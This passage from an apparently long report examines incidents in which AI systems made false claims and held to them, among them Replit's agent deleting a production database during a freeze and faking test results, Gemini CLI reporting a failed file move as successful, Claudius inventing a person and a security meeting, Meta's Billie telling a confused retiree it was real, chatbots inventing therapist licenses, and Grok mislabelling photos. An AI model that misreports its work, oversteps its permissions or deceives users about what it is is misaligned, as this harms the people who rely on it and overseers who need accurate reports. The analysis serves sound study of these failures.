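SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted it was a true code freeze. A user who switches to planning has stopped asking for changes. A real freeze would have to block changes even while the agent is working normally, for example by removing its permission to write files.

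Replit's later documentation reflects the separation of development and production databases. According to its *Data recovery* page, users can restore a development database to a saved checkpoint and a production database to a chosen point in time. The production database opens in read-only mode in Replit's database tool, according to another help page, so a user can look for a missing record without risking another change.

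These measures limit what an agent can destroy and make the damage easier to undo. They do much less to prevent invented data and false test results, which Lemkin had complained about first. An agent confined to a development database can still claim that a failed test passed, and the user will discover this only by running the test or reading its output.

### The folder that Gemini CLI thought it had made

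Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that takes instructions in a text window and runs commands on the user's computer. He described himself as a "curious product manager" rather than a developer, according to Slashdot. He asked the agent to move the files from his coding experiments with Claude into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the incident to 21 July 2025.

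1. Gemini ran `mkdir`, the command that makes a new folder. The command apparently failed and created nothing.
2. Gemini went on as though the folder existed and ran commands to move Gupta's files into it.
3. Gemini treated the moves as successful. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and in the file manager, checked the path again, and could not find it. The old folder was empty.
4. Gupta asked Gemini to put the files back. According to LatestLY, it tried to move them out of the folder that did not exist.
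5. After several failed searches, Gemini gave up and wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." It said that it had lost his data.

The second step could have destroyed the files because, when a destination folder doesn't exist, Windows may treat the folder's name as a new name for the file being moved. For example, if a user tries to move files A, B and C into a missing folder called "Project", A may be renamed "Project", then B replaces A and C replaces B, leaving only C. Slashdot and AI Incident Database both report that every file but one was overwritten.

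The cause of the loss is less certain than the loss itself. Gupta warned that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked and had written the analysis with help from AI, according to a passage that a reader quoted on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in a discussion copied on frontpage. Windows may overwrite a file, ask for confirmation or refuse, depending on which program runs the command and with what settings. If files did overwrite one another, there should have been a single file named "anuraag_xyz project" where Gupta expected a folder, with the same contents as the last file moved.

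According to Gemini's message admitting failure, `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and the move commands had sent the files "to an unknown location". This conflicts with the widely reported account that the files were overwritten. A commenter in *Another AI fail*, a forum discussion of the incident, also objected that Gemini's explanation made no sense.

#### Does it meet the three conditions?

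The first two conditions are fairly easy to meet. Gemini treated the move as successful when it had failed, which a check of the folders would have shown. Gupta told it that the files were missing, which put the claim in doubt.

It is unclear whether this case meets the third condition. After Gupta objected, Gemini searched for the files and tried to move them back. Its commands still depended on the missing folder existing, but searching for a file is different from telling the user that it is there. If Gemini also wrote something like "the files are in the new folder", it was insisting. The published accounts do not include such a reply, and they end with Gemini withdrawing its claim of success. The AI Incident Database lists what it calls a purported record of the full conversation, attached to Gupta's bug report. The relevant replies are those between his first objection and the final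 message.

On the available evidence, the agent made a false report and eventually retracted it, but the evidence does not establish that it insisted on the falsehood. The retraction came too late to help because the move had caused the damage before Gupta knew anything was wrong.

### Later complaints about coding agents

Users have since posted similar complaints on Google's developer forum. In *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, one user says the agent deleted files without being asked, including folders belonging to rival AI products. When the user challenged it, the agent reportedly explained the bug while "defending itself", and gave a folder called "claude" as an example of one that would be deleted. The user suspected either a serious fault or a very strange coincidence.

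This incident would count as a case if the agent repeated an earlier false claim when defending itself. But the complaint is one user's report, and its short description does not establish what the agent first claimed or what it continued to claim. The user offered screenshots, and someone replying on the forum asked for them and the logs so that developers could determine whether the cause was a software fault or an unintended command. The user also mentions fake recovery reports in other incidents, but without enough detail to show who had questioned them.

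Another user on the same forum reported in *CRITICAL BUG* that an agent in Antigravity, a Google coding tool, had wiped an entire drive. The agent wrote that it felt "useless" and took full responsibility for the "irreparable damage", but in the same message it explained how to recover the files from cloud storage or with special software. This is another example of a confession that describes the damage inconsistently, but it is not a case of insisting on a falsehood, because the agent did not defend a false report in that message.

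### Why "I panicked" is not evidence of panic

People usually give some weight to a confession because the person making it can lose a job, money or freedom. A language model can't lose any of these, so a humiliating confession from one isn't more credible. Gemini's confession referred to its "gross incompetence", and the one from Replit's agent described a catastrophe. Such language suits an apology for a serious mistake, but it doesn't show that the rest of the account is accurate.

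Replit's agent overstated the damage in its confession, claiming that it had destroyed every version of the database when a version had survived. This was the least accurate part of the confession, but the confession's severity could have led readers to trust it.

Lemkin's question to the agent already mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, and the reply quoted by Tom's Hardware repeats all three. A sycophantic model could have produced much of that reply by agreeing with him. The figures for executives and companies are more useful because they were not in the question and someone could check them against the restored database.

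The explanation for the deletion is harder to check. According to Gizmodo, the agent said it had panicked after finding what looked like an empty database, and had then run the command that deleted the data. SaaStr repeated this as the cause. But if the database was empty when the agent looked, something had already removed the records, and the agent's account has the events in the wrong order. If the records were still there, the query that found none was faulty. The agent's claim that it panicked doesn't establish which of these happened.

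edzieba, a commenter on the Tom's Hardware article, argued that a model asked for its reasoning will produce something common enough in its training text to be plausible, and that this text includes "plenty of excuses for failures". "I panicked" is a common excuse, so the agent may have written it for the same reason that, in Willison's view, ChatGPT claimed to have double-checked *Varghese*.

### The case for asking anyway

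On Hacker News, programmers discussing Gupta's loss disagreed about whether it is worth asking an agent why it did something. One, chowells, argued that the agent will only role-play how a person might answer. Another, gpm, replied that the model can still read its context, which may contain thousands of lines of commands and output, and find the likely mistake much faster than a person can. They added that some products do not show the user the whole context.

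An agent that has its earlier commands in context can point to the one that deleted a file, which gives the user a useful lead to check. It does not have the same kind of access to the process that led it to choose that command. When asked for a reason, it reads the record and generates an explanation that fits.

Another commenter, nullc, suggested testing the difference by inventing a record of things the agent never did, then asking it why it did them. According to nullc, the agent will explain them anyway. If it does, it cannot be remembering a decision, because it never made one. This is one programmer's experience, but the test is easy to repeat, and it resembles the experiments in which Nam and colleagues presented wrong answers to a model as its own.

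An admission can also be correct. The same discussion includes an extract from gpm's work with Claude, which deleted a whole source file while trying to remove one function. Although nobody had objected, Claude wrote, "Oops! I made a mistake." It then ran an undo command, which worked because an earlier instruction had made it save a version after every command. The deletion command and the restored file confirm the admission.

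### What to check instead

An agent's command log should contain each command, the time it ran, and its output. Most commands also return an exit code, a number that is zero if the command succeeded and nonzero if it failed. If Gemini's `mkdir` failed, the log would normally contain an error message or a nonzero exit code. The claim that the command "failed silently" is therefore worth checking, because the agent may have overlooked an error.

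A model may also misreport a failed command because the error never reached it. The commenter gpm had seen products cut the output short or fail to tell the model that a command had failed. A full investigation therefore requires both the computer's output and the text the model received. If the error appears only in the computer's output, the model was working from an incomplete record. If it appears in both, the model wrote a false report despite having the evidence.

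Someone can check a database by counting its records and comparing them with a backup. Many databases also keep a log of changes, which can show when records were deleted and which account deleted them. In Lemkin's case, such a log could show whether the database was already empty when the agent queried it, and whether the deletion came before or after the invented reports. The simplest way to check the unit test is to run it again on the same version of the code.

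Version history can show what an agent did to files. Programmers commonly use Git, a tool that saves snapshots of a project so that they can restore them or compare them to see, for example, whether a file changed during a freeze. But Git covers only what somebody saved, and it keeps its history in a folder that an agent may be able to delete along with everything else. Several programmers in the Hacker News discussion therefore advised keeping a copy on another machine.

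Restoring data can also erase evidence. According to the Replit guide quoted by The Stack, a rollback reverses the "AI conversation context" as well as the files and the database. A user who rolls back immediately may recover the records but lose the conversation in which the agent said they were gone. Copying the chat and the log first is safer, unless the delay puts more data at risk.

These records don't show why the agents acted as they did. But a developer who has saved the full context can test an explanation such as "I panicked because the database looked empty". They would run the agent many times from the same point in a copy of the project, half the time with the empty result and half with a normal one. If the agent ran the destructive command in 30 of 100 runs after an empty result and in 2 of 100 after a normal one, the empty result would be a likely trigger. If the rates were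 about the same, the explanation would be wrong.

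## Chatbots that insisted they were people

In the spring of 2025, an AI agent running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. That spring, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger told a retired chef that it was real and gave him an address in New York. Other chatbots claimed to be licensed therapists and gave license numbers.

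Unlike Bing's remark that it was "perfect and superior", which nobody could check, these claims are easy to disprove because a language model has no body, apartment or license. It is harder to judge whether the user was asking sincerely and whether somebody had set the chatbot up to play a person.

### Claudius and the blue blazer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the shop for about a month with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was nicknamed Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees. Workers from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

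On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius cited a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". That night, it also claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with the firm.

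The next morning, Claudius promised to make the deliveries in person, wearing a blazer. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

The dispute ended with another falsehood. Claudius wrote in its internal notes that it had met with security and learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke was real. Claudius gave the employees this explanation and then stopped claiming to be a person. Anyone who believed the explanation would have stopped looking for a fault in the agent.

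The argument about Sarah probably counts as insisting. An employee objected, and in the same exchanges Claudius added an invented visit to its account of its dealings with Andon Labs. The blazer case is less certain, because Anthropic describes Claudius as alarmed after employees objected but doesn't quote it repeating that it could make the delivery. Words such as "irked" and "alarmed" are Anthropic's interpretation of the messages and don't establish that Claudius felt anything.

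Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It mentions that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius's instructions said it was using email when it was using Slack. It also says that models can be unpredictable when they work through very long contexts.

The notes may have contributed, though Anthropic does not propose this. Claudius needed them because its full history was too long for its context. If an agent writes a false event into its notes and rereads them later, the entry looks like a record of something that happened. The April Fool's meeting was in the notes before Claudius told employees about it. It is unknown whether Sarah also began as a note.

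Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a period in which the shop used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. It mentions the blazer episode only as a past event and describes no repeat. Anthropic changed too much at once to show which change helped, if any did. The newer system also behaved oddly at times. For example, Claudius and a second agent that acted as its manager sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night.

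### Big sis Billie

Unlike Claudius's customers, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old in New Jersey, seems not to have known that Big sis Billie, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger, was software. He had suffered a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

Wongbandue's family gave Reuters the transcript of his chats with Billie, about a thousand words long. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) quotes the main lines. Wongbandue addressed Billie as a sister at first, and told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot flirted with him, said it had feelings for him and offered to visit. When he suggested that he visit it instead, it said that it was only a 20-minute drive away and could leave its apartment door unlocked.

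Wongbandue wrote, "Billie are you kidding me," and repeatedly asked the chatbot whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a door code and the kind of address people use in sample forms, "123 Main Street, Apartment 404 NYC."

This exchange meets all three conditions for a case. Billie had already described itself as a woman with an apartment, Wongbandue questioned this, and Billie stood by the claim in its reply. The word "real" alone might be ambiguous, since software is real too, but Billie also said it was blushing, which software cannot do.

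Horwitz reports that a notice at the top of the screen read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but Billie's first few messages pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" stayed under the name in small type, but a blue check mark appeared beside the profile picture. Meta, Facebook's owner, says the mark is meant to show that a profile is authentic. If a user had noticed both and asked Billie which to believe, the chatbot's answer would have contradicted the accurate "AI" label.

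Wongbandue's wife, his daughter and the police all failed to keep him at home, and on the evening of 25 March he set off with a suitcase for the train to New York. He fell near a parking lot in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck, and died on 28 March.

His daughter Julie told Reuters that he probably would not have believed someone was waiting for him if the chatbot had not said it was real. The order of the messages supports her, because he asked for the address only after the chatbot said this. But he had already offered to visit before he asked whether Billie was real, and his illness had affected his judgment, so it is uncertain whether a truthful answer would have stopped him.

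Meta declined to comment on the death or on why it lets chatbots tell users that they are real people. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", a reference to the fashion model whose likeness an earlier version of the chatbot had used. Meta did not dispute the transcript. Four months after the death, Billie and other Meta characters still assured a Reuters reporter that they were real and often suggested meeting in person. Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

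### Therapists with license numbers

Meta wrote Billie's character itself, but users create most of the characters on its platforms. In April 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* described weeks of conversations with user-made therapist chatbots on Instagram, which Meta owns. One told the reporter that it was a licensed psychologist. When asked about its credentials, it invented a doctorate, a board certification, more than ten years of experience and a license number, LP94372, which it offered to help the reporter verify with the licensing boards.

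The offer made the claim sound safer to believe, though anyone who accepted it and searched a board's register would have found that the claim was false. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint to regulators, describes another character that claimed to hold two licenses. It was the most popular therapist on Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. When testers asked for one of its license numbers, it refused, saying that its code of ethics forbade sharing the number and that doing so could lead to lawsuits. The complaint calls this explanation false.

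A Meta character called "therapyy" claimed licenses in Washington, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 more jurisdictions. Its "secure link" to the verified information led to a page that did not exist.

The same testers created a character named "Trauma therapist" and specified in its description that it was unlicensed. It told them it had a North Carolina license and gave the number 5255. The state social work board's public search tool listed nobody with that number. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* places this test on Meta's platform, but the complaint places it on Character.AI.

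Most of these exchanges do not clearly count as insisting. Asking for a license number, like Steven Schwartz's request for copies of the court decisions, doesn't cast doubt on a claim. The 404 Media reporter was hesitant, but asked the chatbot only "What credentials do you have?" The transcripts do show the chatbot elaborating with numbers, rules and links as soon as someone asked for details. None of the testers is reported to have told a character that its number was false.

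In May 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asked a court to stop Character.AI's parent company from practicing medicine without a license. A state investigator had searched the site for "psychiatry" and chosen a character named Emilie. He said he felt sad, empty and tired, and Emilie offered him an assessment. It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid license to practice medicine there. The investigator verified the petition under penalty of law, so his account is better evidence than an anonymous screenshot, although it comes from one side of a lawsuit.

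### What an assigned persona does

A persona is a description of the character a chatbot should play, and it usually goes into the model's context before the user types anything. On Character.AI, creators fill in a name, a tagline, a description, a greeting, a voice and search tags. On Meta's AI Studio, they could describe what the chatbot does in up to 1,000 characters, and Meta's software suggested the name and tagline. When a reporter for eWeek typed only "Therapist", the tool produced a smiling middle-aged woman called "Mindful Maven".

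The model has to make up everything else during the conversation. Suppose somebody creates a sea captain character. If a user asks how long the captain has been at sea, the product is meant to give an answer like "twenty years", and "I am a language model" would spoil the story. "Are you a real captain?" is harder to answer because it could be a line in the story or a serious question about the product. A model that always stays in character will say yes in either case.

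In *Mata*, ChatGPT's own inventions had filled the context by the time Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real. With a persona, a person supplies the false premise from the start, and the model has to depart from its instructions to answer truthfully. Emilie's public description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Real psychiatrists have license numbers, so a model playing one can produce a number even if nobody wrote it into the description.

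The link is less direct for Billie. It opened conversations by calling itself "your older sister and confidante", which suggests a human being, but Horwitz does not quote its hidden instructions, so it is unclear whether they told the chatbot how to answer when asked if it was real.

The testers' unlicensed therapist shows that a model can also contradict the description of its persona. However, the character's name suggested a professional, and the tester had opened by writing that they were "glad to see you are a licensed therapist", which a sycophantic model would agree with. Repeating the test with a neutral question, such as "Do you have a license?", would help separate the influence of the name from that of the tester's opening.

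Claudius's instructions included the sentence "You are a digital agent" and did not tell it to be human. They explained that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it. They also called it the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a "home office". Most shop owners in a model's training text are people, so the role may have made Claudius more likely to act like a person despite the explicit statement, but this is a guess.

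The difference affects how such replies can be prevented. Billie's answer suited its character, so Meta could change it by deciding when its chatbots must break character. Claudius's promise to deliver goods was useless to the shop, and Claudius already had the correct information about itself, so telling it again that it was software might not have helped.

### Role-play or deception by design?

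Companies that host these characters tend to present them as fiction. *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, an essay from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, quotes a Character.AI spokesperson who said the site had "robust disclaimers" against relying on characters for professional advice. The site's most popular therapist character carried the warning, "This is not a real person or licensed professional." Meta's terms prohibit users from asking its chatbots for professional advice, and Character.AI's prohibit them from submitting content that seeks to provide medical or legal advice. These terms place some of the responsibility on the people who consult or write the characters. On this view, someone who reads the warning and then asks a fictional doctor for her license number is taking part in a fiction, and the number she gives is part of it.

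In a 2025 complaint, consumer groups call this deception. The Consumer Federation of America argues that the companies built and run the models, while creators fill in a few boxes and have little control over what a character will say. Its best evidence is the unlicensed therapist, because the model contradicted what the creator had truthfully written. The groups add that the warnings disappeared after the first messages, and that after the testers stopped using the site, Character.AI emailed them to promote ten therapist characters. They point out that the company already blocks some characters, such as Superman and Adolf Hitler, so it could block licensed professionals too.

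Critics of Meta cite its internal rules for acceptable chatbot behavior, a document of more than 200 pages obtained by Reuters. The rules placed no restrictions on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users, and they included "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Livia Garofalo, a researcher at Data and Society, wrote in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* that, given these rules, the outcome was "essentially, predicted". Alison Lee, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told Reuters that companies blur the line between chatbots and human relationships because attachment keeps people using the product.

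The role-play argument works only if the user knows the chatbot is playing a role. Wongbandue had told the chatbot he was confused, and Horwitz found no point where Wongbandue asked for romantic role-play. When he asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot stayed in character and misled him about a fact he was about to act on. Meta also could not blame a user for the character, because Meta had created it.

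The documents don't prove that Meta's chatbots gave such answers "by design". A missing rule shows that Meta allowed the answers or never considered them, but not that it wanted them. Reuters' later tests found that Billie's behavior had not changed, though Meta may not have known about Wongbandue's death until reporters asked. The charge is stronger for the false licenses, because journalists had reported them in April 2025 and four US senators complained to Meta in a letter dated 6 June. 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists* quotes the letter's phrase "blatant deception". The senators also wrote that their staff had reproduced many of the results.

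The Petrie-Flom Center essay takes a position between the two. It describes chatbots' blunt claims to medical credentials as probable "design mistakes", which companies have good reason to remove now that a medical board has sued over them. It leaves open whether a disclaimer can outweigh a character's claims to the contrary.

### Later changes to products and rules

Meta changed its therapist characters within weeks of the first report. By June 2025, according to 404 Media, they answered questions about being a "licensed therapist" with a prepared statement that they were not licensed. Characters unrelated to therapy gave the same statement when a user mentioned the phrase, which suggests that the software was reacting to particular words. If so, the change would not have stopped other false claims. Later that summer, Billie was still telling people that it was real.

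After Reuters asked about its internal rules, Meta removed passages that had allowed romantic conversations with children and said it was revising the rules. It did not change the parts that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role-play with adults.

New York and Maine have passed laws requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a person. New York requires the disclosure at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Such reminders would help a user who had forgotten or never noticed that the chatbot was labeled as AI. But Billie's conversation with Wongbandue also began with a notice about AI, and a reminder every three hours does not determine how a chatbot should answer a user who asks in between whether it is a person.

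Other laws restrict what a chatbot may claim. California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from using terms that falsely imply a health care license. Tennessee has a narrower ban on mental health titles, and Oregon has one on nursing titles. Pennsylvania had no such law to use against Character.AI over its chatbot Emilie, so it relied on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a license to claim to be a doctor. The state had to show only that Emilie had claimed to be licensed, not that it had harmed anyone or given bad advice. In the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the governor's office also proposed requiring companies to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human. No court had ruled on the allegations when Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* discussed the lawsuit that May.

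## Wrong answers about pictures and spelling

On 13 September 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode claimed that the word "seventeen" contains three e's, when it has four. ChatGPT spelled the word aloud correctly but kept its answer despite repeated corrections. A year earlier, Grok, which answers questions publicly on X, had told users that a new photograph from Gaza came from Yemen and that real footage of a killing was a joke.

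Anyone who hears "seventeen" spelled out can count the e's, whereas checking a therapist's license number means searching a register. Users who had watched the killing had also seen the evidence themselves. The photograph of the starving child was harder to judge by eye because it didn't show which country she was in, but the agency that took it had a record of its origin.

### Four e's in "seventeen"

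*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) quotes much of the exchange. ChatGPT told Husk that it was running on GPT-6, which it called "pretty much" the smartest model available. It then offered to go through the word, listed its nine letters in order, and concluded, "Those are three e's."

When Husk objected, ChatGPT answered, "I said three e's. And it's three." He told it that there were four, and it replied, "It's still three." After he had pointed out the four e's about five times, ChatGPT said "Alright" and fell silent. When Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, it said, "No, it's still three."

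This exchange meets all three conditions for a case. ChatGPT did almost nothing but repeat itself, and it neither invented a source nor blamed Husk's hearing. If he had stopped recording at "Alright", viewers could easily have taken it for a retraction. Landymore writes that the chatbot "snaps" and "sulks", but those words describe how a synthetic voice sounded to him.

Husk has a reason to publish failures and discard correct answers. He posts a failure nearly every day and had collected more than 15 million likes on TikTok by April 2026, according to Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026). Viewers can't tell how many attempts a video took, but the failures themselves are probably genuine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that one of them, the voice mode's inability to start a timer, was a "known issue". An OpenAI employee replied to the "seventeen" video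 with an explanation and did not dispute what it showed.

Husk had asked about the same word in July, just after OpenAI released a new voice model. That time ChatGPT answered "two", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*. The voice mode got the question wrong at least twice, with a different number each time.

### The model behind the voice

The employee said that ChatGPT's voice mode was running GPT-Live-1, an older model than GPT-6. It could delegate a question to a more powerful model but had not done so in the video. If this is right, ChatGPT's claim about which model was speaking was also false.

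Landymore does not name the employee, who was replying on X, not issuing a company statement. But the explanation agrees with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which describes a model that listens and speaks at the same time. GPT‑Live handles the conversation itself and delegates questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work to a background model. At launch on 8 July, the background model was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI promised to replace as newer models came out. Users can choose how much reasoning they want, but a stronger background model can't correct answers that GPT‑Live gives without consulting it.

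Calling the model "older" is accurate but could mislead, because OpenAI was still launching it when it made the mistake. GPT-Live-1 was two months old and had replaced a voice mode that Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, describes as based on a model from the GPT-4o era. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced GPT-Live-1's release to outside developers on 10 September, three days before Husk's video.

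The explanation accounts better for the first wrong answer than for the later ones. Counting the letters in a short word looks easy, so a system that delegates only hard questions would probably answer directly. Once Husk objected, the conversation contained a clear sign that the answer might be wrong. He asked the employee why a user's objection would not trigger delegation, and the employee called this a "good point".

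ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture may have had a similar cause, since CJR blamed the software that decides whether to search the web. Both products had a stronger check available but did not use it. OpenAI could make GPT-Live delegate to the second model whenever a user disputes a fact. This would slow the conversation and cost more, and users also dispute true answers, but the second model would at least use more computing power to consider the question.

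### Why models miscount letters

Before a language model processes typed text, software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The software replaces each token with a number from a fixed list, and the model works with those numbers. Suppose that "seventeen" is token 4812 on some model's list. The number itself doesn't show that the word has four e's.

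A model can still learn spelling indirectly, because its training text includes dictionaries, word games and people spelling out their names. So it may spell a word correctly without having learned how many times each letter appears. GPT-Live-1 also failed a famous test, counting the r's in "strawberry". Gizmodo notes that most models now pass it, but that developers may have trained them on the answer.

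The usual remedy is to have the model write the word one letter at a time. Each letter then normally becomes a separate token, and the model only has to count a short list. In Husk's video, ChatGPT spelled the word aloud letter by letter and still got the answer wrong, so tokens can explain a bad first guess but not, by themselves, why it stuck to three afterwards.

The spoken format may be part of the reason. Voice models generally cut sound into short slices, so a spoken "e" may not be as distinct to the model as a typed one. The model may also count poorly. For example, it may treat the double e in "-teen" as one, which would give three, but the answer of "two" in July does not fit that explanation.

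ChatGPT's repeated "three" was also in the context, and the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that this made it less likely to change its answer. Spelling the word aloud in a new conversation and asking for the number of e's could separate these explanations. If the model answered four, its earlier answers had probably kept the error going in the video. If it answered three, it had a problem with counting, and typing the same letters would show whether the audio input caused it.

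A similar dispute in August 2025 took place in text, so sound cannot explain it. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5, the sociologist Kieran Healy asked it how many b's are in "blueberry". The word has two, but ChatGPT said three and kept saying so as he argued, according to the blog minimaxir (2025). Healy (2025) published the conversation with mock-academic captions, one of which describes the thesis as "defended in the face of objections, and further elaborated". He added that he had met PhDs with the same "commitment to their particular blueberry". Other users reproduced the error, but not every time.

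### Grok and the girl in Gaza

On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed Mariam Dawwas, a starving nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Users on X asked Grok where the picture came from. Grok answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. The false answer spread, and critics accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation.

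*Grok, is that Gaza?*, an AFP report by Orsini and Mahieddine, quotes Grok's answer when challenged on its claim that a photograph was from Yemen in 2018: "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." This added a second false claim, since no reliable source could have placed the photograph there and then. Grok eventually acknowledged the error, but when questioned further the next day, it again said the picture was from Yemen.

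The first dispute probably counts as insisting, although AFP quotes only that sentence from the exchange. The next day's replies are weaker evidence because they may have gone to new users who had not objected.

Grok also misplaced other photographs from Gaza that summer.

| Subject of the photograph | Where and when it was taken | What Grok said |
|---|---|---|
| Mariam Dawwas with her mother | Gaza City, 2 August 2025 | Yemen, October 2018 |
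| A girl in a crowd, pleading for food | Gaza City, 26 July 2025 | Iraq, August 2014 |
| Yazan Abu Ful, aged two, with his mother | Shati refugee camp, 23 July 2025 | Yemen, 2016 |

The dispute over the girl in the crowd has the best timeline, because *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025), a fact check by the Australian agency AAP, gives times for two of Grok's posts. Grok had been telling users that the picture showed a girl from the Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State group. After users objected and attached corrections, Grok posted at 2:59 a.m. on 28 July that the photograph was genuine, recent and by Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press (AP), and that "no 2014 match exists". About 30 hours later, at 9:18 a.m. on 29 July, it wrote that "the image is confirmed as a Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS in Iraq, not Gaza".

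In the correct post, Grok claimed to have checked AP's archives. It may have done so, or it may have taken the details from users' corrections already in the discussion. As with ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked *Varghese*, the wording doesn't show whether a check took place.

Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethicist interviewed by AFP, pointed out that correcting a chatbot does not retrain it, which helps explain why corrected errors came back. When a user tags Grok under one post, the new conversation may not include a correction made under another.

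### Similar pictures, different places

A model that accepts pictures converts them into numbers too, typically by dividing each picture into small squares. It learns what the numbers mean largely from pictures paired with text, such as captions. Pictures that look alike produce similar numbers, so the model tends to describe them in similar words.

This works well for naming what is in a picture, since most things that look like a bicycle are bicycles, but badly for naming the place and date. A thin child in her mother's arms may look much the same in Gaza as in Yemen, and Diesbach said that a sensible answer would have listed both, along with almost any other country suffering a famine. The photograph of Mariam Dawwas was also only days old, so unless Grok searched for it, the closest match in its training data had to be a different picture.

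Dirga found two older Reuters photographs that Grok may have confused with the one of the girl in the crowd in Gaza, though neither matches it. One, from Rodi Said's 2014 pictures of Yazidi refugees, shows a girl of similar age and features. The caption of the other, by Youssef Boudlal, is about a Yazidi girl fleeing violence in Sinjar, which is close to Grok's description.

Grok's details also varied. In one reply it credited Said and gave the date as 11 August 2014. In another, quoted in DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025), it gave 10 August. If Grok had found the photograph's original record, the dates should have matched. The mismatch suggests that it was generating details to fit a resemblance.

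Tracing a picture's origin requires a different method, such as a reverse image search, which compares the picture with an index of images on the web and returns the pages where copies appear. DW's search on Google led to AP, which had published 11 photographs from the same scene, including one of the same girl from another angle. AP's database recorded the time and place. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) also relied on AP's records for the pictures of Yazan. Readers can open these records, unlike Grok's "verified sources."

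#### Did Grok's instructions cause the error?

Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, suggested that Grok's published instructions might be partly responsible. Under them, Grok was supposed to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased when it searched for information on a controversial question. Diesbach went further and said that Grok showed strong biases in line with Elon Musk's ideology. Either the instructions or such biases could help explain why Grok gave so little weight to the news agencies that had published the photographs.

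But Grok's instructions and owner don't explain why it chose Yemen. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral that is partly trained on AFP's articles, had different instructions and a different owner, and it also answered Yemen when AFP showed it the picture of Mariam Dawwas. A simpler explanation for both errors is that the chatbots confused one starving child with another, though Le Chat might have picked up Grok's answer, which was already circulating online.

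Berry also observed that Grok may reproduce the phrases of a fact check without performing one. Its false replies about the girl in the crowd included "confirmed", "per Reuters" and "multiple fact-checks". Users then cited those replies as proof that newspapers had misused an old picture.

### The shooting of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist and ally of President Trump, at a university in Utah. Videos of the shooting spread quickly on X, and one user asked Grok whether Kirk could have survived. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* quotes Grok's reply that Kirk "takes the roast in stride with a laugh" and "survives this one easily".

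A second user asked what Grok was talking about and pointed out that Kirk had been shot in the neck. Grok answered that this was "a meme video with edited effects" and "not a real event". When another user objected, Grok wrote that Kirk had been debating and that somebody had added the effects as a joke. It added, "No actual harm; he's fine and active as ever."

These replies count as insisting because Grok maintained the same false claim after each objection, even though the objections came from different people. The second reply was also consistent with the first. Grok had already treated the shooting as a comic "roast", and a joke video could explain both the roast and the apparent gunshot. Bing had similarly changed the year so that its claim about a film still held.

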